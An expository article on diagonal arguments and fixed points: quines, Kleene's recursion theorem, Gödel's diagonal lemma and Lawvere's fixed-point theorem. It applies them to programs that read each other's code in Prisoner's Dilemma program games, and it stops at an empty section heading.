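# Diagonal fixed points, Lawvere's theorem, and agents that reason about their own decision procedures

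## Programs, proofs and games: the background

A computer program is a text, and programs can take texts as input. A programmer can therefore write a program that can read its own text and act on facts about itself, such as what it will output in a given situation. This construction relies on the diagonal argument, which mathematicians first used to prove that certain lists can never be complete. The argument yields fixed points. In general, a fixed point of a function f is a value x such that f(x) = x. In logic and computing, a fixed point is a program or sentence equivalent to a description that mentions it. Decision theorists and game theorists use such programs to model agents that reason about their own choices, or about other agents whose code they can read.

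Two difficulties seem to rule such agents out. Suppose a program decides what to do by first simulating itself, step by step, to find out what it will decide. The simulated copy starts by simulating another copy, and so on, so no copy ever reaches a decision. The run also can't finish in any finite number of steps t, because the simulation would take at least t steps and acting on the result would take at least one more. The second difficulty is that a text of n characters that quotes itself in full must contain all n characters plus two quotation marks, which makes at least n + 2 characters. It seems that only an infinitely long text could do this.

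Self-reference causes no trouble when the repetitions eventually stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) uses the factorial as its example. Since x! is x times (x − 1)!, and 0! is 1, the calculation of 4! proceeds through 3!, 2! and 1! and stops at 0!. Self-simulation never reaches a stopping point, because every copy runs on the same input as the one before.

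Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described the same regress for two programs that each receive the other's text as data. The obvious plan is to simulate the opponent and then pick the best reply. If both programs do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and in Howard's words "both programs will compute indefinitely". The step count fails here too, since each program would have to run longer than the other.

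Both difficulties have solutions. A text can avoid containing a full copy of itself by containing one passage twice, first as instructions and then in quotation marks. Howard used this method to write a short algorithm in English that recognises its own text, and Kleene's recursion theorem extends the method to any computable recipe that uses "this program's own code". The regress of simulation needs a separate solution. Instead of running its opponent, a program can look for a proof of what the opponent will do. It can also skip the simulation now and then at random, like the programs that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) analyse in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. The diagonal argument limits these solutions because, for any program meant to predict all others, it produces another program that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite.

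### Programs and the functions they compute

Every program in a given programming language is a finite string of characters. We can list all such strings, with shorter ones first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order, and identify each program by its position in the list. This number, or equally the text itself, is the program's code. Any other numbering would also work, provided that a program can convert texts into numbers and back. Any program that works on numbers can therefore take a program as its input.

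A function from natural numbers to natural numbers is computable if some program outputs its value for every input. Many programs produce an output for only some inputs. For example, a program might receive x and try y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a y with y² = x. It stops and outputs 3 on input 9, but runs forever on input 10. This program computes a partial function, which may have no value for some inputs. A function that has a value for every input is total.

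Partial functions are unavoidable here because of the interpreter, a program that takes any program's code and an input, and runs that program on that input. Simulating an opponent just means running its code on an interpreter. But if the simulated program runs forever, the interpreter does too, and there is no general way to tell a long calculation from an endless one.

### Sentences as numbers

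Proofs are an alternative to simulation. For a program to handle proofs, they too must be texts that it can check. The standard setting is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms govern zero, the step from x to x + 1, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that a property holds of every natural number if it holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. A proof in PA is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which either is an axiom (arithmetical or logical) or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule.

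Gödel showed in 1931 how to turn formulas and proofs into numbers. He gave each symbol a positive number and encoded a sequence of numbers as a product of prime powers. The sequence 3, 1, 2 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factorising 600 recovers the sequence. A formula is a sequence of symbols and a proof is a sequence of formulas, so each has a code. A mechanical check can then determine whether the number x encodes a proof of the formula with code y. Gödel's system, which he derived from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, has a formula for this relation, as does PA. Each system proves its formula for every pair of numbers in the relation and refutes it for every other pair.

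Programs can be encoded too. A run that halts leaves a finite record, which a number can encode, so "program p outputs C on input q" is a sentence of arithmetic. If p outputs C, PA proves the sentence by checking the record step by step, and if p outputs something else, PA refutes it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) relies on this to prove theorems about programs written in any language. Earlier work on games between programs had invented special languages to do this.

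Once proofs are encoded as numbers, arithmetic can express provability. For any sentence φ, let □φ ("box φ") be the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of φ". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes □φ from PA ⊢ φ, which is the claim, made from outside PA, that PA proves φ. Because □φ is a sentence in the language of PA, it can be a line in a PA proof or part of a longer sentence such as □φ → ψ, "if φ has a proof in PA, then ψ".

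If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, because it can verify the proof. If PA does not prove φ, then □φ is false, but PA may be unable to prove that, since it would have to rule out infinitely many candidate proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a program that ignores its input and always outputs D. PA proves that the output is D, so anyone who trusts PA will conclude that it has no proof that the output is C. But PA cannot prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so showing that PA fails to prove even one sentence would show that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A stronger theory, PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, easily proves that PA has no proof that the output is C.

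To trust PA is to assume that it is sound, meaning that every sentence it proves is true of the natural numbers. This is a stronger assumption than consistency, which requires only that PA never prove both a sentence and its negation. Programs that act on proofs depend on soundness. As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, finding a proof about an opponent guarantees how the opponent behaves only if the proof system is sound. This assumption is made from outside PA. Its nearest counterpart inside arithmetic, for a single sentence φ, is □φ → φ, which PA proves for only some sentences, as determined by Löb's theorem.

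A search through all possible proofs may never end, so a program that must stop needs a limit. The sentence □ₖφ means that φ has a proof in PA of at most k symbols. Only finitely many strings are that short, so a program can decide whether □ₖφ is true by checking them all.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The games that follow have two players, each with a fixed set of actions. Every combination of actions gives each player a payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each cell below lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

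| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1: D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who defects against a cooperator receives 3, the temptation payoff, and the exploited cooperator receives −1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 0. A player therefore gets one more by defecting than by cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (3 rather than 2) or defects (0 rather than −1).

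A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is better for both players, but either could then raise their own payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

The payoffs used for the prisoner's dilemma vary between papers. Howard uses 3, 2, 1 and 0, for instance, while Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses 4, 3, 1 and 0. The dilemma requires only that the temptation payoff be the highest, followed by the payoffs for mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited. This order determines which combinations of choices are equilibria when players do not randomise, but the sizes of the gaps also matter when players randomise and compare average payoffs.

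### Games between programs

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's code as input and outputs an action. Write p(q) for the action that program p outputs on the code of program q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, the players receive the payoffs for the pair of actions p(q) and q(p). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Tennenholtz introduced the term with this definition in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), and traced the idea to von Neumann's account of a program as both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare.

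Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when players submit programs, because no program can earn more than 0 against one that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the two programs that always play those actions form a program equilibrium.

In the ordinary game, the argument for defecting compares C with D while holding the opponent's *action* fixed. This argument can fail in the program game, where a player comparing submissions holds the opponent's *program* fixed instead, and that program may respond to different code with a different action. Switching to a program that defects can make the opponent defect too, which lowers the player's payoff from 2 to 0 instead of raising it to 3. Mutual cooperation can therefore be a program equilibrium. The simplest programs that achieve it cooperate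 with exact copies of themselves and defect against everything else.

Such programs need their own code to make the comparison. Oesterheld assumes that the rules supply it, but adds that the same results hold without this assumption, because a programmer can write programs that reproduce their own code.

The definition also assumes that p(q) exists, which may fail if programs simulate each other without end, so the rules must prevent or handle that case. Tennenholtz avoided it by using a language without loops, in which every program halts but none can run an arbitrary opponent. Oesterheld allows either programs that are certain to halt or a rule that treats a run that never ends as a default action, such as defection. The default rule is well defined, but a referee could not establish that a run never ends just by waiting. Howard considered fixed time limits and the weaker requirement that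 each program eventually halt.

Under that weaker requirement, a program can simulate its opponent for N steps, copy the opponent's action if the simulation has finished by then, and defect otherwise. With a large enough N, it correctly predicts any given opponent that halts against it. Howard imagined a hierarchy of such programs with larger and larger N and no top level. The method is useless between equals, because two copies with the same N each need more than N steps to run. Both simulations are cut off early and both programs defect, although each would have cooperated if its simulation had shown the other cooperating.

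Searching for proofs can avoid this failure. Suppose A cooperates only if it finds a proof that B cooperates, and B applies the same rule to A. Critch and colleagues use a version of Löb's theorem to show that a finite proof exists. It might seem that a proof about B would need to contain a proof about A, which would need to contain another proof about B, and so on. They liken this mistaken picture to a stack overflow, the crash that follows when a program calls itself too many times.

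### How the two lines of work met

Cantor used the diagonal argument in 1891 to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of two symbols. Gödel used it to build his undecidable sentence in 1931. Kleene published the recursion theorem in 1938, "with little explanation", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions*. Lawvere's *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (1969) derived the arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski from a single fixed-point theorem, but *The gate of self-address* (2026) cautions that Kleene's theorem about program codes is a separate result. Game theorists took up self-reference later. Binmore suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. McAfee, in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Howard, in 1988, independently found programs that recognise and cooperate with their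 own copies. Tennenholtz extended the idea to games with any number of players in 2004. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of program texts with proofs about behaviour, and in 2026 Duclaux and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to formalise a version with limited proof searches.

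## How a program can obtain and use its own code

Programmers call a program that prints its own source text a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The program must do this without opening the file that contains it. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, gives this example in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

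The first line stores data under the name s, and the second line contains the instructions. The data is a template for the whole program, with a gap, marked %r, where the data itself belongs. In Python, `s % t` fills the gap in template s with t. The mark %r inserts t in quotation marks, written as a programmer would type it. Inside the quotation marks, \n stands for a line break. Filling the gap also turns a doubled percent sign in the template into a single one.

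One run goes as follows:

1. Python stores the template in s. It has 20 characters: `s = %r`, a line break, and `print(s %% s)`.
2. Python starts to evaluate `s % s`. It copies `s = ` and reaches the gap, which it fills with s in quotation marks. The line break inside s becomes \n again, and the doubled percent sign stays doubled, because Python does not process the inserted text a second time. The result so far is the program's first line.
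3. Python copies the rest of the template, a line break and `print(s %% s)`, and reduces the doubled percent sign to one. This produces the program's second line.
4. The print instruction displays both lines.

The instructions use the data twice, as the template and as the text that fills it. A text can't quote itself in full, because it would have to be longer than itself. Using the data twice avoids this problem, since the quoted passage can spell out the second line and have the two characters %r where a copy of the passage would go. The passage is 23 characters long, including its quotation marks, and the whole program is 40.

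Printing plays no special role here. The expression `s % s` produces the program's text, and the program can then do something else with it:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

This program prints 50, which is its own length in characters.

In *Algebra of Self-Expression*, Moss (2023) contrasts Python quines, which rely on string substitution, with a quine in Lisp. The Lisp program contains a function that takes a text x and returns the expression "x applied to the quotation of x". The program applies this function to the function's own text, so it returns the whole program.

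### Kleene's recursion theorem

Kleene's theorem extends the method from printing to every computable use of a program's code, in any general-purpose programming language. Let Q(x, y) be a computable function, possibly partial, where x is the code of a program and y is an ordinary input. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) describes such a function as a "blueprint" for what a program should do with its own code. Write {p}(y), in Kleene's notation, for the output of program p on input y. The theorem states that for every such Q there is a program p with

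{p}(y) = Q(p, y) for every y.

If Q(p, y) has no value, then p runs forever on y.

The proof begins with a function s that maps each program x to the program "on input y, run x on the pair (x, y)", so {s(x)}(y) = {x}(x, y). Computing s(x) only requires pasting the text of x into a fixed template in two places. This doesn't involve running x, so s(x) exists even if x runs forever on every input.

Now let m be a program that takes a pair (x, y) and computes Q(s(x), y). Such a program exists because s and Q are both computable. Let p = s(m). Then:

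- {p}(y) = {s(m)}(y), because p is s(m);
- {s(m)}(y) = {m}(m, y), by the definition of s;
- {m}(m, y) = Q(s(m), y), by the definition of m;
- Q(s(m), y) = Q(p, y), because p is s(m).

In the step {m}(m, y), the program m runs with its own text as its first input. The definition is not circular, because the programmer can write m before p exists. To do so, the programmer only has to include instructions for computing s(x) from whatever x is given as input. Once m is written, its text determines the text of s(m).

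The program p works like the quine. It contains the text of m twice, once as instructions to run and once as data for those instructions. When p starts, it runs m on m, which pastes the text of m into the template and produces s(m), the code of p. Fenner (2024) points out in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* that no program starts with its own description available, so it has to produce that description in the first part of its run.

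The proof is short enough that it can look like a trick. In *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Moschovakis (2010) reports that Kleene fitted the theorem and its proof into the last two lines of a section of his 1938 paper. When students asked how he had found it, Kleene replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had "fiddled around" with the fact that a program can fix one input of another program in advance, which is what makes s available. Moschovakis suspects that similar results in the lambda calculus, an earlier model of computation, had guided Kleene. In *Diagonalization and the Recursion Theorem*, Owings (1973) complained that the popular proofs were "barbarically short" and that many people found the theorem almost paradoxical.

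Textbooks often state the theorem in a form due to Rogers, which says that for every total computable function f from codes to codes, some program p behaves exactly as the program f(p) does. To derive this from Kleene's version, let Q(x, y) be the output of program f(x) on input y. The program p is a fixed point of f in behaviour, but its code may differ from f(p). Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, illustrates the difference with f(n) = n + 1. This function changes every code, yet by the theorem, two consecutive programs in the numbered list compute the same function.

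### What programs can do with their code

The theorem allows a programmer to write "this program's own code" anywhere in an algorithm. For example, let Q(x, y) be 1 if x = y and 0 otherwise. The theorem then gives a program that outputs 1 when its input is its own text and 0 for every other input. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives this self-recognising program as a standard application. Programs that cooperate only with their own copies depend on the same comparison.

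A program can also run its own code on a different input. Let Q(x, n) be 1 if n = 0, and otherwise n times the output of program x on n − 1. The theorem then provides a program p that computes the factorial of n by running its own code on n − 1, and so on down to 0, so the programming language needs no built-in way for a program to call itself. The method is slow because each copy has to assemble the code again and the interpreters run inside one another.

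Fenner gives an example of a program p that searches for a proof that it runs forever. It ignores its input and goes through all finite strings in order, checking whether each one is a PA proof of the sentence "p runs forever". If it finds such a proof, it halts. Assume that PA is sound. If p found a proof, it would halt, and PA would have proved a false sentence. So p never finds one and runs forever, which makes "p runs forever" a true sentence with no proof in PA. PA cannot prove the negation either, because the negation is false. This proves Gödel's first incompleteness theorem under the assumption of soundness. Anyone who accepts that assumption can work out that p runs forever, but p's search never finds a proof of this.

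### Gödel's diagonal lemma

The diagonal lemma lets sentences refer to their own codes in much the same way. *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser* (2022) dates it to 1934, four years before Kleene's theorem, and credits it to Gödel and Carnap. In PA, the lemma states that for every formula A(y) whose only free variable is y, there is a sentence G such that

PA ⊢ G ↔ A(⌜G⌝),

where ⌜G⌝ is the numeral for G's code. In other words, PA proves that G is true exactly when G's code has the property A.

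Quine found a version of the construction in ordinary English. Writing the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" after its own quotation produces a sentence that describes itself as false, although it contains no expression like "this sentence". It works like the Python quine, since the phrase appears once in quotation marks and once in use.

In arithmetic, substituting a number into a formula takes the place of quotation. Given a formula with one free variable and code x, replace the variable with the numeral for x. The result is a sentence about the number x, and d(x) is the code of that sentence. This operation is mechanical, so PA has a formula D(x, y) that represents it: for each number n, PA proves that d(n) is the only y for which D(n, y) holds. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* then runs as follows, with a few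 letters changed:

1. Let B(x) be the formula "there is a y such that D(x, y) and A(y)". It means that d(x) has the property A.
2. Let m be the code of B(x), and let G be the sentence B(m).
3. G comes from putting the numeral for m into the formula with code m, so the code of G is d(m).
4. Written out, G is "there is a y such that D(m, y) and A(y)".
5. PA proves that d(m) is the only y for which D(m, y) holds, so PA proves that G is equivalent to A(d(m)).
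6. Since d(m) is the code of G, PA proves G ↔ A(⌜G⌝).

The two proofs match step by step:

| | Kleene's theorem | Diagonal lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Given | a computable function Q(x, y) | a formula A(y) |
| Self-application | s(x): the program that runs x on (x, y) | d(x): the code of the formula x with the numeral for x put in |
| Template | m computes Q(s(x), y) | m is the code of B(x), "d(x) has the property A" |
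| Template applied to itself | p = s(m) | G = B(m), with code d(m) |
| Result | {p}(y) = Q(p, y) | PA ⊢ G ↔ A(⌜G⌝) |

Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, proves both results with the same five-line calculation from Lawvere's theorem. *Naming and diagonalization, from Cantor to Gödel to Kleene* attributes the resemblance to the fact that, in both cases, the functions have names that can be used as inputs to the functions. A program can take a program's code as input, and a formula can be about the number that encodes it.

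The fixed point in Kleene's theorem is a program whose outputs match a description, while the fixed point in the diagonal lemma is a sentence G that is provably equivalent to A(⌜G⌝), the statement that G's code has property A. As Higuchi notes, G and A(⌜G⌝) are different strings of symbols. The proof also depends on G's exact wording, because two provably equivalent formulas usually have different codes. If one of them has code n, the property "equals n" is true of its code but false of the other's. Yanofsky's version of the proof treats equivalent formulas as a single object, which is risky for this reason.

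The choice of A determines what G is about. If A(y) means "the sentence with code y has no proof in PA", then G is Gödel's undecidable sentence. The proof of Löb's theorem applies the lemma to a different condition about provability.

### Two programs that refer to each other

Two programs can each make use of both codes. Let Q₁(x₁, x₂, y) and Q₂(x₁, x₂, y) be computable functions. The double recursion theorem, which Fenner credits to Smullyan, says that there are programs p₁ and p₂ with

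{p₁}(y) = Q₁(p₁, p₂, y) and {p₂}(y) = Q₂(p₁, p₂, y) for every y.

In *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, Imamura (2026) derives this from Kleene's theorem by treating the pair as a single program with a switch. For any program x and i = 1 or 2, let t(x, i) be the program that, on input y, runs x on (i, y). Kleene's theorem gives a program e whose output on (i, y) is Qᵢ(t(e, 1), t(e, 2), y). Let p₁ = t(e, 1) and p₂ = t(e, 2). On input y, p₁ runs e on (1, y), so it outputs Q₁(p₁, p₂, y). Similarly, p₂ runs e on (2, y) and outputs Q₂(p₁, p₂, y). The argument works for any finite number of programs.

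If Q₁ returns x₂ and Q₂ returns x₁, each program prints the other. Moss notes that there are cycles of every length, in which each program prints the next and the last prints the first.

Imamura used the theorem to solve a practical problem. Two computers have to check each other's software before they exchange confidential data. Each compares a hash of the other's software, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with an expected value. The expected hashes can't simply be written into the two programs, A and B. Adding A's hash to B changes B's hash, so the copy of B's hash inside A is now wrong. Correcting that copy changes A's hash, which makes the copy inside B wrong, and the corrections never end.

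Imamura wrote a tool that avoids this by giving both programs the same block of data, which contains the distinctive part of each program. A short function can reassemble the full text of either program from this block. In a test with two Python programs, each rebuilt the other's source exactly and computed its hash. In a second test, on isolated virtual machines at Amazon, a 0.9-kilobyte description of the pair produced two programs of only 3.4 kilobytes each. Rebuilding and hashing the partner's source took less than a tenth of a second.

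Each program can use the theorem to obtain the text its partner should be running, but the theorem provides no evidence that the other computer is running it. To check this, Imamura's method relies on trusted hardware or system software that measures the running program. The Python test had no such safeguard, because each program computed and reported its own hash.

The double theorem also requires someone to construct both programs together. Players in a program game submit their programs separately, so each program receives its opponent's code as input and needs only Kleene's theorem to obtain its own.

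### Having the code without knowing the output

A program with access to its own code can easily compute facts about the text, such as its length, but facts about its output are harder to obtain. The direct method is to run the code, so let Q(x, y) = {x}(y). Kleene's theorem then guarantees only that {p}(y) = {p}(y), which is true of every program. The program that the proof constructs runs forever, because each copy starts by simulating another copy on the same input.

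In one of Fenner's exercises, a program runs its own code and then reverses the result. If the outputs are 0 and 1, then Q(x, y) = 1 − {x}(y), and the recursion theorem gives a program p with {p}(y) = 1 − {p}(y). Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation, but there is no contradiction, because p runs forever and neither side has a value. The theorem can hold for *every* computable Q only because it allows programs that never halt.

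Analysing the code without running it does not work in general either. Suppose a program T could decide, for any program, whether it outputs 0 on every input. By the recursion theorem, there is a program p that, on any input, runs T on p's own code and outputs 1 if T returns yes and 0 if T returns no. Either way, T is wrong about p. Yanofsky uses this argument to prove Rice's theorem, that no program can decide whether the function computed by a given program has a particular property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do.

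Call a program minimal if no shorter program behaves the same way. Fenner shows that no program E can list infinitely many minimal programs and nothing else. If E existed, a program p could compute its own length, run E until it listed a program M longer than p, and then behave exactly as M does. But p would be shorter than M, so M would not be minimal. Therefore, although a program can compute its own length, no general method can determine whether a shorter program would do the same job.

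These results rule out methods that work for every program, but they don't determine what someone can prove about a particular one. For instance, PA proves that the 50-character program above prints 50. If a program searches for a proof about its own output, its success depends on which sentences about the program PA can prove.

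## Lawvere's theorem: the general form of the diagonal argument

Kleene's theorem and the diagonal lemma have matching proofs because both use the same short calculation. Lawvere turned that calculation into a theorem in 1969. In a 2006 commentary, he wrote that he had wanted to demystify the results of Gödel and Tarski by deriving them from "some very simple algebra". He stated the theorem in the language of category theory, but the calculation needs only sets and functions.

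### The theorem for sets

Let A be a set of names and B a set of values. A table is a function E that takes two members of A and returns a member of B, with E(a, x) as the entry in row a and column x. Every member of A therefore serves as both the name of a row and an input. If A is the set of program texts, for example, E(a, x) could be the output of program a on the text of program x.

Row a is the function from A to B that sends x to E(a, x). In a representing table, every allowed function g from A to B appears as a row, so some a satisfies E(a, x) = g(x) for every x. Depending on the application, the allowed functions may be all functions, only the computable ones, or only those that a formula can define. The only requirement is that if α is an allowed function from B to B, then the function that sends x to α(E(x, x)) is also allowed.

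Lawvere's theorem states that if E is a representing table, then every allowed function α from B to B has a fixed point. The proof takes three steps:

1. Given α, let g(x) = α(E(x, x)). To find g(x), look up the diagonal entry in column x and apply α to it.
2. Since g is allowed, it appears as some row a. So E(a, x) = α(E(x, x)) for every x.
3. Put x = a. Then E(a, a) = α(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of α.

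The theorem is just as useful in reverse. If some allowed α has no fixed point, then no representing table exists, and the proof shows which row is missing. Let B be {0, 1} and let α swap 0 and 1:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **Row 1** | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| **Flipped diagonal** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The function 1, 0, 1 differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1 and from row 2 in column 2. Adding it as row 3 does not complete the table, because the new name 3 also adds a column. Whatever the entry in row 3, column 3 is, the new flipped diagonal has the opposite value there. For finite tables, counting shows faster that some function is missing, since three names can't label eight functions. The diagonal argument also works for infinite tables, where there is no such simple count.

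Yanofsky shows that the flipped entries need not lie on the diagonal. Flipping one entry in each column is enough, as long as every row contains a flipped entry. Flipping row 0 in column 1, row 1 in column 2 and row 2 in column 0 gives 1, 0, 0, which is also missing from the table. Yanofsky asks, but does not answer, whether self-reference then plays any real part in these arguments.

### A table that exists

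When all functions are allowed, the theorem never produces an interesting fixed point. If B contains two different values b₀ and b₁, the function that sends b₀ to b₁ and everything else to b₀ has no fixed point, so no representing table exists. Higuchi concludes that such a table exists only if B has exactly one element and A has at least one. Bauer (2017), in *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability*, makes the same point about ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false. He looks for useful cases in a logic without that principle.

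Allowing fewer functions also gives useful cases. Higuchi gives an example in which A and B are both the collection of all sets of natural numbers. Each number in a set a encodes an instruction of the form "once the input contains every member of u, output n", where u is a finite set. E(a, x) is the set of numbers that the instructions in a output when the input is x. In Higuchi's coding, 14 means "output 4 whatever the input" and 98 means "output 7 once the input contains 1 and 2". So if a = {14, 98}, then E(a, {1}) = {4} and E(a, {1, 2}) = {4, 7}.

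A function is allowed if each output number depends on only finitely many members of the input and enlarging the input never removes an output number. Every allowed function f has a row, which is the set of all instructions "once the input contains u, output n" for which n is in f(u), so by Lawvere's theorem every allowed function has a fixed point. For example, the function that adds 1 to every member of a set and then inserts 0 leaves the set of all natural numbers unchanged. The function that sends each set to its complement has no fixed point, but it isn't allowed, because enlarging the input removes numbers from the output.

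The theorem does not determine which fixed point the calculation produces. For example, the function that inserts 0 into a set has every set containing 0 as a fixed point. The smallest of these is {0}, but Higuchi notes that proving that the calculated fixed point is the smallest one would take a further argument.

### The categorical statement

A category consists of objects and maps between them, with a rule for composing maps. Choosing a category is a way of fixing which functions are allowed. The objects might be ordered sets, for example, and the maps only those functions that respect the order. Lawvere's statement uses these notions:

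- The terminal object 1 behaves like a set with one member. A map from 1 to A picks out a single point of A.
- The product A × B is an object of pairs. A map into A × B amounts to a map into A together with a map into B. There is therefore a diagonal map from A to A × A, which sends x to (x, x).
- The exponential Bᴬ is an object whose points correspond to the maps from A to B. It comes with an evaluation map, which takes a point of Bᴬ and an input and returns the value.
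- A map e from A to Bᴬ is point-surjective if it reaches every point of Bᴬ. Every map from A to B then has a point of A as its name.

A category is cartesian closed if it has a terminal object, products and exponentials. In any such category, if there is a point-surjective map e from A to Bᴬ, then every map from B to B has a fixed point. The table is E(a, x), the value of e(a) at x.

Lawvere's own hypothesis was slightly weaker. It required only that for every map g there be a point a such that E(a, x) and g(x) agree at every point x of A. Category theorists call such an e weakly point-surjective. The difference matters because two maps can agree at every point without being equal. Higuchi's example is a category of sets with a mirror symmetry, whose maps must respect the symmetry. Suppose A has three members, one that the symmetry leaves in place and two that it exchanges. Only the member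 that stays in place counts as a point, so two maps can agree there and still differ on the exchanged pair.

The theorem's conclusion can fail if the rows only come close to every function. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in an online reference work on category theory, gives an example where B is a circle and A is the natural numbers. A function from A to B is then an infinite sequence of points on the circle. Some numbered list of these sequences comes arbitrarily close to every such sequence, which makes the list an epimorphism, a common categorical counterpart of a surjection. But a quarter turn of the circle moves every point, so it has no fixed point and the conclusion fails.

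Cartesian closure alone does not guarantee fixed points. The category of sets and functions is cartesian closed, yet the function that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point. Higuchi gives the example of a table on {0, 1} in which E(a, x) is 0 if a = x and 1 otherwise. Its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The exponential contains all four functions from {0, 1} to {0, 1}, but the two constant functions have no row. The diagonal is (0, 0), and flipping it gives (1, 1), one of the missing functions. Anyone applying the theorem has to show that the required rows exist.

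Lawvere also observed that the theorem doesn't need exponentials, because the condition on E makes sense in any category with products and the proof is the same. But he suspected that nobody would have found this condition without first thinking of a table as a family of functions. Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, adds that Yanofsky's version for sets loses no real generality. Lawvere's theorem concerns only what maps do to points, so we can treat maps that agree at every point as the same map. This gives a category whose objects are sets with some structure and whose maps are functions that preserve it.

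### The classical cases

In the following cases, α has no fixed point, so the required table cannot exist.

| Result | A | B | E(a, x) | α | What cannot exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor's theorem | any set | {0, 1} | 1 if x is in the subset named by a, otherwise 0 | swaps 0 and 1 | names in A for all subsets of A |
| Russell's paradox | all sets | {0, 1} | 1 if x is a member of a, otherwise 0 | swaps 0 and 1 | a set of exactly those sets that are not members of themselves |
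| Halting problem | programs | {0, 1} | 1 if a halts on input x, otherwise 0 | swaps 0 and 1 | a program that computes E |
| Tarski's theorem | codes of formulas with one free variable | sentences, counting provably equivalent ones as the same | the sentence "formula a is true of x" | negation | a definition of truth inside a consistent theory |

In Cantor's theorem, the simplest case, the missing row is the set of every x that is not in the subset it names. Russell's paradox uses the same calculation, with a table that records which sets are members of which. Higuchi stresses that the paradox refutes only the assumption that every property determines a set. Standard set theory avoids the paradox by allowing a property to define only a subset of an existing set.

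For the halting problem, E is a well-defined function, but no program can compute it. Each row records the inputs on which some program halts. If a program computed E, another program could use it to halt on exactly those x for which E(x, x) = 0. The flipped diagonal would then be a row, which is impossible.

In Tarski's case, a fixed point of negation would be a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to its own negation, and a consistent theory has no such sentence. Lawvere first showed that a consistent theory cannot define the relation "formula a is true of x". He then extended this result to truth. If a theory could express both truth and the substitution of x into a, it could define the relation as "the sentence produced by substituting x into a is true".

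Incompleteness follows similarly. Suppose a consistent theory has a formula for provability and proves "φ is provable" exactly when it proves φ. If the theory also proved or refuted every sentence, this formula would define truth, which Tarski's theorem excludes. So some sentence is undecidable in the theory. Higuchi warns that choosing a different α is not enough to prove the second incompleteness theorem, because the proof needs further facts about how the provability formula behaves.

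In the remaining cases a table exists, and the theorem, or at least its calculation, gives a fixed point. P(y) stands for any formula with one free variable.

| Result | A | B | E(a, x) | α | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point combinators | lambda expressions | lambda expressions | a applied to x | applies f | an expression b equal to f applied to b |
| Recursion theorem, Rogers's form | programs | partial computable functions | the function computed by the program that a outputs on x | replaces program n with f(n) | the function computed by both p and f(p) |
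| Diagonal lemma | codes of formulas with one free variable | sentences, counting provably equivalent ones as the same | formula a with the numeral for x put in | turns G into P(⌜G⌝) | a sentence G provably equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) |

The lambda calculus fits the theorem most directly, because every expression is a function that accepts any expression as input, including itself. The notation λx.M denotes the function that sends x to M. The function g that sends x to f(x x) is itself an expression, a = λx.f(x x), so we don't need to search for its row. The fixed point is a applied to a, since a a = f(a a). A fixed-point combinator is a single expression that turns any f into a fixed point of f, and λf.(λx.f(x x))(λx.f(x x)) is one. Moschovakis suspected that Kleene found the fixed-point theorem in the lambda calculus, where it arises naturally, and then translated it into the recursion theorem.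 *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory* (2024) states this as fact.

### When the change depends on the code

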